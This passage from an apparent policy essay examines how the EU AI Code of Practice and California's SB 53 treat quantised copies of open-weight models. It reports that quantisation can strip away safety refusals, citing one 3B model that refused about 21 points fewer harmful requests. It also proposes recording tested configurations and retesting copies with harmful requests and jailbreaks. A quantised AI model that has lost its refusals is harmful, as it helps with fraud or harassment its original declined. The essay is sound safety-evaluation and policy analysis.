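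Matching benchmark scores can thus help a developer to reduce testing, but they are not enough by themselves. The benchmark condition is also different from a capability match. It requires scores "lower than or equal to" the reference's, so a badly damaged copy passes as easily as a perfect one. That makes sense for dangerous abilities, because a less able model is usually less useful to an attacker. It offers no protection against lost refusals. The GPTQ copy of Llama 3.2 3B scored slightly lower than its original on both knowledge tests, so it would have met this condition while refusing about 21 percentage points fewer harmful requests. (The Code doesn't apply to so small a model.)

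Only the third condition can protect against lost refusals, and it is weaker than it looks because it covers only *known* differences. A developer that hasn't tested the quantised version's refusals doesn't know of any loss. The Code does require a safety margin wide enough to allow for missing information and measurement error, and a regulator could argue that published cases of quantised models losing refusals are reasonable grounds for concern. A direct requirement to test refusals would be clearer. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study in a European Commission collection, proposes using safety benchmarks alongside capability thresholds, and doing so here would close this gap.

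A developer whose model qualifies can skip several steps:

- evaluation by independent outside experts before release;
- free access for outside evaluators after release;
- publication of a summary of the model's safety report;
- the update that the AI Office otherwise receives every six months, if the model qualifies for every systemic risk identified.

The developer still has to justify the claim in its report to the AI Office. If the reference later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the steps it skipped.

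The Code is voluntary, and many of the companies whose models people quantise have not signed it. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists OpenAI, Google and Mistral AI as signatories, but not Meta, Moonshot AI, DeepSeek or Alibaba. The AI Act can still apply to companies that haven't signed, but the volunteers who convert their models would hardly ever make commitments under the Code.

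### What California's SB 53 requires

California Senate Bill 53 (SB 53, 2025) requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a transparency report when they release a new model or, in the words of the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Whether quantisation counts as a substantial modification is debatable, because rounding changes nearly every weight but is meant to preserve the model's behaviour.

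SB 53 also relies on fixed standards, since it requires large developers to set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack. It addresses catastrophic risk, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) summarises as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A quantised model could become much more willing to help with fraud or harassment without causing harm near that scale.

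The committee's analysis adds that the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures. A developer can therefore probably publish a report without giving the precision of the model it tested. A developer that did include the precision could still remove it from the public version if necessary to protect a trade secret. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* would then require the developer to describe the kind of information removed, justify the removal as far as it safely could, and keep the full text for five years.

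### Naming the tested version and retesting copies

Ferrara proposes in Tech Policy Press that evaluations be required to name the configuration users get, which he calls a small request that would take little effort. Some developers already do something similar. Moonshot, for example, stated that it ran all its published tests of Kimi K2 Thinking at INT4. It is less clear how consistently government institutes record the precision when they evaluate open-weight models.

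Reporting the number of bits alone would not be enough, since two 4-bit files of the same model can behave quite differently. Banterhearts lists the minimum that a safety report should record: the exact quantised variant, the program and its version, the source of the chat template, the sampling settings, the versions of the safety classifiers, and the graphics card and its driver. A checksum, a short code computed from the file, would also let users confirm that they have the version the evaluator tested. Ferrara is right that recording all this takes little effort, since it can be written down in a few minutes.

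He also wants quantised versions retested for bias in open-ended answers, in more than one language. That takes more computing time, especially if every copy that volunteers upload is retested. Kadadekar's 51 versions took about 35 GPU-hours of safety runs and 15 of judging, roughly one GPU-hour each. The table compares this with larger tests, assuming that people have made 20 quantised versions of a model.

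| Test | One version | Twenty versions |
|---|---|---|
| Automated safety test, model of up to about 7 billion parameters | $0.75 | $15 |
| Automated safety test, trillion-parameter model at 4 bits | $85–$340 | $1,700–$6,800 |
| Expert evaluation of one risk, two people for 20 days | $32,000 | $640,000 |

The first row uses the $0.77 an hour that Kadadekar paid for a rented card. The second assumes one server with eight GPUs at $3 per GPU-hour, three hours to download and load the model, and 2,000 prompts at 500 tokens per second, with replies of 500 or 10,000 tokens. It excludes the cost of scoring. The third assumes $800 per person per day.

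Volunteers could easily afford to test small models automatically, and a website that hosts the files could run the tests for them. Testing every copy of a very large model would be a burden for a volunteer but a modest expense for a company. Repeating expert evaluations for every copy is unrealistic, whatever the model's size.

Banterhearts considers separate safety tests mandatory for each model, because one rule can't cover them all. At Q2_K, Llama 3.2 1B's overall safety score fell by 35 points, while Llama 3.2 3B's rose by 6. A sensible compromise would be to run automated tests on every widely used quantised copy, using plain harmful requests, some jailbreaks and some open-ended questions. Experts could then concentrate on the original model and repeat only the work that an automated test gives them reason to doubt. For rarely used copies, the uploader could state that nobody has tested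 the file.
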